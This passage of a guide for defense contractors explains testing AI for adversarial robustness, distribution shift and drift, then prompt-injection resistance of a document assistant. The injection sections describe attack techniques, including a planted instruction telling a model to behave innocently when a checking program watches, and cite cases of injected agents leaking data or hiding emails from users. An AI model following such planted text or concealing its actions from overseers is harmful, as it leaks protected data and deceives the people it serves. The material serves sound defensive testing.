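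DARPA has made similar criticisms. On its GARD page, it describes common measures of robustness as "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security". Its 2025 announcement of SABER says that most demonstrations of adversarial attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* goes further, stating that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that the field has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings. DARPA was seeking support for a program to fill this gap, but the admission is still notable because the agency had already spent years on defenses against such attacks.

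However, the altered stop sign and the patches in APRICOT are physical objects, so attacks are not confined to image files. Attackers also need less inside knowledge than the laboratory setting suggests, because transfer attacks work without the target's parameters and GRAPHITE can work from labels alone. The lack of a demonstrated attack in the field is weak evidence of safety because, according to DARPA, the department has little ability to assess its deployed systems for such weaknesses. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, treats attacks on military AI as a risk to strategic stability. This shows that governments take the possibility seriously, but not that anyone has carried out such an attack.

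The realism of a small digital change depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who writes an email to the document assistant chooses every character, so a digital attack on its filter is close to what they could really do. Digital attacks are less realistic for the parts inspector. A classifier may fail at 8/255 even though no sticker an operator could make would fool it, because the operator can't control every pixel. Another may do well at 8/255 and still accept a cracked part with a bright patch on it, because the patch changes a few pixels by far more than eight steps.

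A contractor can still run PGD or the modified AutoAttack on the inspector. Doing so takes little time with ART or HEART and is useful for comparing two versions of a classifier or checking whether a vendor's defense has any effect. But the contractor should not report the result as the chance that someone on the factory floor could get a bad part accepted. To estimate that chance, the contractor has to put altered parts under the camera.

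## How is robustness under distribution shift tested?

To test a model under distribution shift, a contractor lists the conditions the model must work in, measures its accuracy separately in each, and compares the worst result with a minimum chosen beforehand. Shift can occur without an attack. The parts inspector's inputs change when an electrician replaces a lamp, and the document assistant's change when a supplier starts sending scans instead of text files.

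### Is this a security test?

Kressel and colleagues leave reliability out of SAFE-AI because they do not consider it directly related to security. On this view, the quality department should deal with an inspector that misjudges brackets under a new lamp. But their list of threats does not fully separate reliability from security. They recommend watching for drift (a shift that develops while the system is in use) to detect backdoors and unvetted changes to a purchased model. For exploitable vulnerabilities, they include CA-2 among the relevant controls and want metrics that account for failure modes such as brittleness.

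In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from allied countries published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance highlights three primary risks: data drift, weaknesses in the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors to review the guidance, but the guidance does not add to the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2.

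One good argument for the agencies' position is that an attacker can choose the conditions. An operator who knows that the inspector misses cracks under the evening lighting can run a bad batch in the evening, without putting a sticker on anything. Similarly, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the defense department's work on AI testing, listed both drift and adversaries who adapt to a system's weaknesses among its reasons for monitoring fielded systems in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022).

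The other argument is that the drifting component may be a safeguard. Suppose the company tuned the document assistant's injection filter on English emails and then takes on suppliers who write in Korean. Nobody has changed the filter, and it still runs every day without logging errors, but it may now catch far fewer malicious messages and no longer be an effective control.

A shift test of such a safeguard therefore belongs in the periodic assessment under requirement 3.12.1. The inspector's poor performance in evening lighting creates an opening for sabotage, and the company should fix it, but it does not expose CUI.

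### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the input, here a photograph, and Y for its correct label. P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label given the photograph. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of an open library that the defense department funds, distinguishes three kinds of shift by what has changed:

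- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. The company installs a brighter lamp, so the photographs look different, but a cracked bracket is still a reject.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A worn cutting tool raises the share of cracked brackets from 1% to 10%, and the cracks look the same as before.
- **Concept shift**, or concept drift: P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. The customer issues a revised drawing with a stricter limit on scratches, so a part that the inspector was right to accept yesterday is now a reject.

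(DataEval's formula for concept drift has an equals sign where it needs "≠", so a contractor shouldn't copy it into a test plan.)

Real events often combine these shifts, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. After a covariate shift, the inspector needs photographs taken under the new lamp. New photographs don't help with a concept shift until someone labels them by the revised drawing. Analyzing the photographs won't reveal that the drawing was revised, so the engineering office has to tell whoever maintains the inspector.

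Label shift can let more cracked brackets through even if the inspector is as good as ever at spotting cracks. If it misses 5% of cracked brackets, 5 bad ones get through in a batch of 10,000 with a 1% crack rate, and 50 get through if the crack rate rises to 10%.

### The two-camera example

Suppose the inspector judges 98% of photographs correctly when they come from camera A, which supplied its training data. On photographs from camera B, which the company added later with a cheaper lens, it is right 78% of the time. Its overall accuracy depends on how many parts pass each camera:

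| Share of photographs from camera B | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 78% | 96% |
| 60% | 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 78% | 86% |

Accuracy fell from 96% to 86% without any change to the model because the company is now inspecting more of the kinds of parts on which the model was always weak. The weakness didn't show in the acceptance test because the results were averaged. A manager who doesn't know this may suspect tampering or order a new model.

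The average can also rise while the model gets worse. If an update lowers accuracy to 96% on camera A and 76% on camera B, and camera B's share of the data falls from 60% to 10% in the same month, overall accuracy rises from 86% to 94%.

A contractor should therefore report a result for each condition, and give the average only with the mix of conditions behind it. The average is irrelevant to an attacker who can steer a bad batch past camera B, where the inspector is right 78% of the time.

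The 78% figure doesn't distinguish between rejecting a sound part and accepting a cracked one. Suppose 1,000 photographs from camera B include 50 of cracked parts, and the inspector gets 220 wrong. The errors might all be sound parts that it rejected, in which case the company loses some time on rechecks, or they might include all 50 cracked parts, in which case the inspector misses every crack. For this reason, *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of shifts in tabular data, replaces accuracy with macro F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight. The inspector's results are easier to read as two figures for each camera, the share of cracked parts it rejects and the share of sound parts it accepts.

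### Running the test

1. List the plausible shifts. The statement of operating conditions is the starting point, and maintenance, purchasing and sales staff can add what has changed in the past two years and what they expect to change next.
2. Collect or simulate examples of each. The tester might photograph the same 200 parts, half of them cracked, under the old lamp and then under the new one, so that only the lamp differs.
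3. Measure each condition separately, for cracked and sound parts. Include likely combinations, because coolant under a new lamp may cause more errors than either does alone.
4. Compare the worst condition with the floor, which is the lowest result that the company will accept anywhere.
5. Monitor the inputs and the results once the model is in use.

The list should include software changes as well as physical ones. NIST warns in its draft overlay for predictive AI that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behavior and introduce drift. For example, an update to the library that shrinks photographs before classification is easy to miss.

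The company has to set the floor before the test, or it will be tempted to set it just below the worst result. Under NIST's draft, organizations would define their own quality metrics and not deploy models that fail them, but the draft contains no numbers. The floor depends on how much harm a missed crack could cause, so it can be lower for a bracket that holds a cable tray than for one that holds a seat.

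Suppose the classifier must catch at least 95% of cracked parts in every condition, and it catches 98% on camera A but only 80% on camera B. To keep using the classifier, the company can take camera B out of service, have a person check the parts it passes on camera B, or retrain it on photographs from camera B. Retraining may change the results for camera A, so the company would then have to repeat the whole test. Results from small groups are noisy, so the worst of twenty will look bad partly by chance.

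### Simulating conditions with NRTK

Real photographs are better evidence than simulated ones, and they are often quick to take in a factory, where changing a lamp takes minutes. Simulation is more useful for conditions the company can't easily produce, such as a lens it hasn't bought yet.

The software company Kitware developed the *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, an open tool for such simulations, with CDAO funding. The tester supplies a photograph and chooses camera properties, such as focal length, aperture or the amount of jitter. NRTK then computes an altered photograph, using a physical model of how sensors capture light. By raising the jitter in small steps, the tester can find the point at which the inspector starts to miss cracks. Kitware designed the tool for testers who have to verify performance claims without seeing the model or its training data. A company that bought its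 inspector from a vendor is usually in that position.

In *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, NRTK's developers call the tool's results "indicative rather than authoritative" and list three inappropriate uses: as the only validation of a model, for regulatory certification or compliance, and for precise predictions of performance. They were still collecting real degraded images to compare with the simulated ones. They also caution that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce a scene in which both occur together.

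Most of NRTK's examples involve aerial images, which are quite different from those taken by a camera half a meter above a bracket. A small contractor could sensibly run NRTK first, see which effects most degrade the inspector's performance, and then reproduce those effects at the real station. The assessment file should be based on the real photographs taken there.

### What benchmarks have shown

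Researchers have long studied these failures with public test sets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 75 computer-generated corruptions to the photographs in ImageNet. There are 15 effects, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each applied at five strengths. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, these corruptions are not chosen to do the most harm.

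Newer networks of the time were much more accurate on clean photographs than AlexNet, the model that made deep learning popular in 2012, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any improvement in relative robustness to corruption. They also found that a defense against adversarial inputs that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against common perturbations. A model can evidently do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a good result on adversarial inputs is little evidence of how the model will perform under a new lamp.

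Computer-generated fog only approximates real fog. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) instead collects ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice, including wildlife photographs from cameras at new locations and tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data. Models with ordinary training did substantially worse on the new cameras and hospitals than on the familiar ones.

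Around the same time, researchers noticed that when they plotted many models by their accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data, the points often lay close to a straight line. They called this pattern "accuracy on the line". As *Data Curation Matters* explains, someone who knows the line can predict a model's accuracy under the shift from its accuracy on familiar data, which would save a lot of testing. A contractor can seldom do this, because somebody must first test many models on both kinds of data to draw the line, and a machine shop has one inspector and a camera that no researcher has studied. The pattern also doesn't always hold. *Data Curation Matters* connects spurious predictions of accuracy under shift with training on uncurated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text).

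By 2025 ImageNet-C had become much less useful for testing large vision models. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that data sets collected from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures, so a high score may only mean that the model saw such pictures in training. The paper introduces six new distortions that even web-scale training data should not contain, and finds that they still cause current models serious difficulty. A vendor's ImageNet-C score for a web-trained model is therefore weak evidence of robustness. This objection applies less to a small classifier that the company trained from scratch on its own clean photographs, because blur may well be new to that model.

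Another criticism, quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes the model has no prior knowledge of a corruption even after repeated exposure to it. A dirty lens in a factory, for example, blurs every photograph in the same way all day, and a system could adjust to that. A contractor has good reason to test with its own parts and cameras, because neither criticism matters much then.

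### Detecting drift with a two-sample test

No list of plausible shifts is complete, so the company also needs to detect conditions nobody foresaw. A drift detector compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well, and estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one measurement at a time, such as the average brightness of a photograph. For any brightness x, let F(x) be the share of the new photographs at or below x, and let F_ref(x) be the same share for the reference photographs. The test uses the largest gap between them:

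KS = max over x of |F(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose the company compares 100 photographs from the week it approved the inspector with 100 from this week. The gap between the two cumulative distributions is largest at a brightness of 120, with 50 of the earlier photographs and 74 of the new ones at or below it. The KS statistic is therefore 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

If nothing has changed, the gap between two samples of sizes n and m exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) only 5% of the time. For two samples of 100, this threshold is 0.19. The gap of 0.24 exceeds it, so the detector reports drift and someone should check the lamp.

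### False alarms

A detector with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm in one of every twenty tests when nothing has changed. If the company runs one test on each of 250 working days, it can expect 12 or 13 false alarms a year. After a few of these, staff will probably stop checking the alarms.

Testing more measurements produces more false alarms. Testers usually convert each photograph into an embedding, which might contain 512 numbers. With a threshold of 0.05, a separate KS test on each number would produce about 26 false alarms per batch. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0001. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the detector misses more real changes. A less strict correction limits the share of flagged numbers that are false alarms.

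The threshold also depends on batch size. With 10,000 photographs in each sample, it falls to 0.019, so the detector will report drift if 50% of the old photographs and 52% of the new ones are darker than some value. That difference is real but probably harmless. With only 20 photographs in each sample, the threshold is about 0.43, and the detector would miss the change from 50% to 74%. One of DataEval's detectors treats a batch as having at most 75 images, even if it has more, so that only a change of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers an alarm.

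Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features relate to each other. DataEval offers two main alternatives. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the two batches as a whole. The images are then mixed and split at random many times to show how large a distance chance produces. A domain classifier is a second model trained to distinguish old images from new ones. A score of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing, so there is no sign of drift. A score near 1 means it tells them apart almost perfectly.

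### A trial run with DataEval

DataEval's *Monitor shifts in operational data* applies four drift detectors to a public collection of everyday photographs. It uses 5,717 training images as the reference and 5,823 others as the "operational" batch. None detects drift, which is correct because both sets come from the same collection. After the guide adds random noise to the operational images, all four detect drift, and 508 of the 512 features have changed.

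The guide then simulates a fault that begins partway through a batch. The first 40% of the images are clean and the rest are noisy, and the four detectors check them in five chunks. All four flag only the last three chunks, so a contractor could use the method to estimate when a lamp began to fail.

In the chunked run, the guide raises the domain classifier's alarm threshold to 0.65, from 0.55 in the earlier run. The first clean chunk scored 0.62, so the earlier threshold would have produced a false alarm. A contractor has to tune its detector the same way, on batches it knows to be normal, and should record the threshold it chose.

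The trial does not measure whether the noise made any model less accurate, but the guide still advises retraining when a detector reports drift. DataEval's explanation of the theory is more careful and leaves people to judge how much an alarm matters. A contractor would do better to follow that explanation and check the inspector's accuracy before paying for a new model.

### Do drift alarms predict errors?

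A detector that judges whether inputs are familiar often doesn't predict how accurate the model will be. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 instances of a model on radar images and compared the model's accuracy with the share of inputs that a detector judged familiar. The two were significantly correlated on only one of the data sets, where the correlation was at most 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy.

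DataEval can also monitor the model's confidence instead of the photographs. For each input it computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is highest when the inspector gives "accept" and "reject" equal probability and close to zero when it is nearly certain. This ignores a new lamp that leaves the inspector as sure of its answers as before, so it avoids some pointless alarms. But it cannot detect an inspector that has become confidently wrong.

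*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows how that can happen. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On familiar data, it tracked performance closely during training, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate saved version of the model had one of the worst perplexities, so selecting by perplexity would have rejected it. The paper attributes the mismatch to the model's growing confidence.

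Out-of-distribution detectors, which score each photograph separately, have a similar weakness. The score may be, for example, the photograph's distance from the most similar reference photographs. These detectors are useful because a batch of 1,000 can pass a drift test even if it includes three parts of a type the inspector has never seen. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that more accurate classifiers are better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs only up to about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the level of a standard older network. Above that, the two are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. If the company wants the inspector to send unfamiliar parts to a person, it should test the inspector on some unfamiliar parts and count how many it sends.

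The company therefore also needs to collect a regular sample of correctly labeled parts. Operators already recheck the parts that the inspector rejects, but this never catches a cracked part that the inspector accepts. If someone examines a random selection of accepted parts by hand under a good light each week, the company can estimate how many cracked parts it ships. The sample would also reveal a concept shift, provided that the person works from the current drawing.

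When results get worse, people outside the quality department should also be told. NIST's draft overlay treats activity outside known performance thresholds as a possible indicator of attack that should lead to notification and incident response. For example, a sudden rise in missed cracks during one operator's shift may be caused by a failing lamp or by the operator.

### Language models

For the document assistant, the relevant conditions are the phrasing of requests, the documents' format and subject matter, and the version of the model the provider is running.

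Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, the accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. That model is old and small, so the figure can't be used to predict how current products will perform, but it shows that testing only one version of a prompt can give a misleading result.

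A provider can also change the model without any action by the contractor. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of generated programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code, so the drop does not necessarily mean the code itself got worse.

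Such a change of format could matter more to a contractor than a drop in arithmetic accuracy. If a filter removes outside links from the assistant's answers, and a new version of the model writes links in a format the filter doesn't detect, the filter will fail even though nobody changed it. EchoLeak got past one of Microsoft's filters by using a link format that the filter didn't detect.

Document format is a particular problem when the assistant reads images. The *LAION-C* distortions caused difficulty for Gemini and GPT-4o, which accept both images and text. Those were the models of early 2025, and the distortions are artificial, but a contractor whose suppliers send crooked scans of old drawings should include some of those scans in the test. New work can also change the subject matter. If a company that has always made brackets starts making circuit boards, its engineers will ask about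 documents unlike any in the original test.

The test resembles the one for the inspector. The tester prepares, say, 50 questions with known answers and 50 malicious passages that the filter should block, then makes several versions of each: reworded, in an email, in a PDF and as a scan. Language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester should first repeat the unchanged prompts to measure how much the results vary. Only differences larger than this variation count as an effect of the shift.

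Suppose the filter blocks 47 of the 50 passages when they appear in emails and 31 when they appear in scans. The 78% average is no more useful here than it was for the two cameras, because an outsider who learns about the gap will send a scan. The contractor could convert scans to text before the filter examines them, or leave external scans out of the index until the filter improves.

The tester should record the model version with every result. If the provider offers fixed versions, the contractor can stay on the one it tested and run the same test set on the next version before switching. If the provider replaces the model without notice, running a shorter version of the test set weekly may be the only way to detect the change.

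## How is resistance to prompt injection tested?

A tester hides instructions in outside material that the document assistant reads, gives the assistant engineers' ordinary requests, and checks whether it does something the company forbids, such as emailing a drawing to a stranger. A tester who uses only known attacks can miss serious weaknesses. For two published defenses, researchers measured an attack success rate as low as 1% with a fixed set of known attacks, and above 95% with attacks adapted to the defense.

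### One stream of text

Software converts a language model's input into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the document assistant, the sequence contains the system prompt, the engineer's question and any passages from a supplier's PDF. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A developer can put labels around the PDF passages to mark them as data, but the labels are tokens too, so they influence the model without guaranteeing that it will treat the passages as data.

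Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases in the language SQL. The attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a badly written website pastes the fragment into its own command. Programmers solved the problem with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input, so the database never runs the input as an instruction. A reviewer can read the code and confirm that every query works this way.

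In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. For example, a supplier cannot open the contractor's drawings, but its PDF may get the assistant, which has access, to open them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so he advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

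The test therefore has to show how often the model follows planted instructions and what the rest of the system lets it do when that happens.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instructions, as when an employee tries to talk the assistant out of its project restrictions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, as when a supplier hides white text in a PDF. OpenAI uses similar definitions in its GPT-5.6 system card, the published report on how it tested the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

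*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intentions of the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful content, and a prompt injection as an attacker working against the intentions of the user. Direct injection blurs this distinction because the user is also the attacker. A contractor should therefore check who the attacker and the victim were in a vendor's tests, since a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still send a drawing outside the company.

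The outsider in the assistant's threat model has no login, so most of the test should use indirect injection. A smaller set of direct injection attempts from an employee's account covers the insider threat.

### Preparing the test

The tester first writes down what counts as failure, as events that a log can show. For the document assistant, two outcomes matter most:

- Content from a dummy drawing reaches a mailbox, website or folder outside the company's boundary.
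- The assistant sends an email that the engineer did not request.

Testers use dummy drawings instead of real CUI, because a successful attack would otherwise cause a real leak. The dummies should carry the same markings as real drawings, so that filters treat them the same way. Each also needs an invented part number and a few dimensions that appear nowhere else in the company's files. The tester can then search outgoing traffic for those dimensions, even if the assistant has dropped the marking. An attacker may ask for the content in an encoded form, which this search could miss, so someone should also read the outgoing messages.

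The test should run on a copy of the system with the same model, permissions and filters but no real CUI in its index. The company should control the mailbox and website that stand in for the attacker's, but both should be outside its boundary.

Next comes a list of every channel through which outsiders' text can enter.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Places to plant a test instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
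| Email | Anyone | Body, subject line, quoted older messages |
| Attachments | Suppliers and customers | Visible text, hidden text, comments, file properties |
| Scans and photographs | Suppliers and customers | Words inside the picture |
| Shared folders | Suppliers with access | New files and file names |
| Web pages, if the assistant can browse | Anyone | Page text, sidebars, advertisements |
| Tool responses | Whoever supplied the data that the tool returns | Free-text fields, such as a message or a review |

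The test itself then has six steps:

1. Collect about 50 requests that engineers really make, such as comparing a quotation with a drawing or summarizing the week's supplier emails.
2. Run each request without a planted instruction and record whether the assistant completes it.
3. Plant an instruction in one channel and run the requests that should lead the assistant to read it. Repeat this for every channel.
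4. Confirm from the log that the assistant read the planted text. If it never retrieved the document, the run is no evidence about the model's resistance.
5. Record which files the assistant opened, which messages it sent or tried to send, and which web addresses it or the engineer's program requested.
6. Develop new attacks on some of the requests and measure their success on the others.

Without the clean runs in step 2, a tester may blame a planted instruction for a leak that would have happened anyway, because an assistant can leak data without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. When the models had no policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate of data exfiltration was 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designed these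 tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

### Judging what the system did

An assistant's own account of its work is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, point out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, which can show no trace of a successful attack. In one of their scenarios, an assistant is asked to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary still looks normal to the user.

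In most of their scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program compared the agent's tool calls with the forbidden action, and a language model then scored the visible answer on criteria that always included whether it concealed the attack. The contractor should use a looser definition of success, because a drawing that has left the company is a leak even if the engineer notices a minute later. Concealment is still worth recording because it shows whether a person would have had a chance to react.

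Language models used as judges make mistakes, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can exploit those mistakes. They verified all their successful attacks by hand. A small contractor can do the same, because mail and network logs show the outcome of most runs and only a few dozen should need a closer look.

The tester should also record how far each attack got. If the mail gateway blocks a drawing that the assistant tried to send, the model still failed to resist the attack, and the company would want to know that before it gives the assistant another way to send data.

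### Three results to report together

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The report therefore needs normal task success, task success under attack and the attack success rate side by side. Suppose the tester makes 100 clean runs and 300 attacked runs with each of three setups:

| Setup | Normal task success | Task success under attack | Drawings that left by email |
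| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant as installed | 94% | 82% | 9% |
| With a strict text filter | 71% | 66% | 2% |
| With email limited to approved recipients | 90% | 79% | 0% |

The filter cuts leaks from 27 to 6, but engineers lose 23 of every 100 tasks. This could easily happen in a machine shop, where legitimate documents are full of commands such as deburring an edge or torquing a bolt, which a filter that looks for instructions may block. The recipient limit disrupts much less work, mainly messages to new suppliers, which engineers have to write themselves. But it doesn't make the model more resistant, and the assistant may still try to send the drawing in 9% of the attacked runs.

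A test run can count as both a completed task and a successful attack. This is the worst outcome for the company because the engineer gets a correct answer and has no reason to investigate.

### Kinds of attack to try

Public competitions and research have produced a fairly stable set of techniques. A tester should write several examples of each and keep them in a restricted file:

- **False authority:** The planted text imitates a message from the system or its developer, either to replace the rules or to add one exception.
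- **Imitated reasoning:** The text looks like the model's own working and contains a justification for the forbidden action, as if the model had already approved it.
- **False change of context:** The text claims that a new session has begun or that the user's details have changed.
- **False prerequisite:** The text presents the forbidden action as a routine step that company policy requires before the user's task.
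- **Redefinition:** The text gives a new meaning to a term in the task, so that the answer keeps its normal format but changes its content.
- **Conditional instruction:** The text tells the model to behave innocently if a checking program is processing it.

Injections that make plausible requests deserve the most testing effort. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. An extra recipient on an email about a quotation, for example, is much harder to spot than a sudden bank transfer. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts were not obviously harmful, so a filter could not flag them without also blocking many more legitimate documents.

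Some attack techniques become less effective as developers train models against them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that imitated reasoning succeeded in more than 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1 and in fewer than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result on a year-old test set may therefore show mainly that the vendor has already seen it.

### AgentDojo and the January 2025 study

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and many later tests build on its design. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes it as a framework that measures an agent's usefulness and robustness. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task" hidden in the data that the agent reads. In early results from Invariant Labs, GPT-4o performed best overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant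 to injection.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed that AgentDojo's built-in attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the testers had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted to them.

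The 11% figure was accurate for old attacks, but a contractor that relied on it would have underestimated its exposure to a determined attacker by a factor of seven.

CAISI also analyzed five injection tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, rising to 80% when an attacker could try each one 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage. A contractor should likewise report a separate success rate for each forbidden outcome, because two assistants with the same average could differ in how often they send out a drawing rather than a harmless email.

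The institute published its extended code, which NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes as a tool for research into hijacking and defenses. A contractor can use it to practice the method, but testing on the simulated bank and travel agency does not replace testing on the contractor's own index and mail system.

### What public competitions found

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company or a government team could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, with at least one success against every model.

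Indirect injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct injection. For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to a leaked drawing, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. A contractor that tests its assistant only by typing malicious requests into the chat window is therefore likely to underestimate the danger.

Zou and colleagues calculate these percentages per user session, and one session can probably contain several attempts. Their overall rate is 12.7%, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The rates also differ in the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted for judging. A test report therefore has to state what it counted as one attempt.

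In the later competition, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both competitions, a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance, so a contractor can't assume that a more capable model will resist prompt injection better.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Their attackers could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call to target, which an outsider seldom would. But a better attacker can exceed this bound. In July 2026 OpenAI reported on GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. On a replica of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders cannot check the result or use the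 tool.

Attacks from these competitions can be useful to a contractor that chooses them carefully. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. The organizers published their test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an openly available model. They picked those 95 because none had transferred to a closed commercial model. If a contractor ran them against a commercial assistant, they would probably all fail, which would not be evidence that the assistant resists prompt injection.

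### Published defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defenses withstand an attacker who knows how they work. They chose 12 defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked each defense with an automated method that generated a text, scored the system's response, and used the score to generate a better text. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the automated results for the main defenses against prompt injection.

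| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text so that the model can tell instructions from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that label text safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
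| PIGuard | A filter of the same kind | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through a reported 2%. Human attackers broke every defense that Nasr and colleagues had them attack. In a subset of scenarios used to compare human attackers with an automated search, the humans collectively succeeded in every scenario and the search succeeded in 69%.

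The automated search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt and had a large computing budget, while a supplier who sends a malicious PDF usually learns nothing until a drawing arrives. The table therefore should not be read as the chance that a real PDF succeeds. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker these advantages to test whether each defense works at all. They also accept that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

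The contractor's own test should include someone who knows the defense. That person should read the filter's documentation, spend a day or two trying to get past the filter, and write down what they tried. If they fail, that is better evidence than a thousand blocked examples from a public list, although it does not prove that the defense holds.

### Results for 2026 models

Gray Swan now repeats its indirect injection competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty targeting agents as companies deploy them. Developers run attacks from earlier rounds against their new models.

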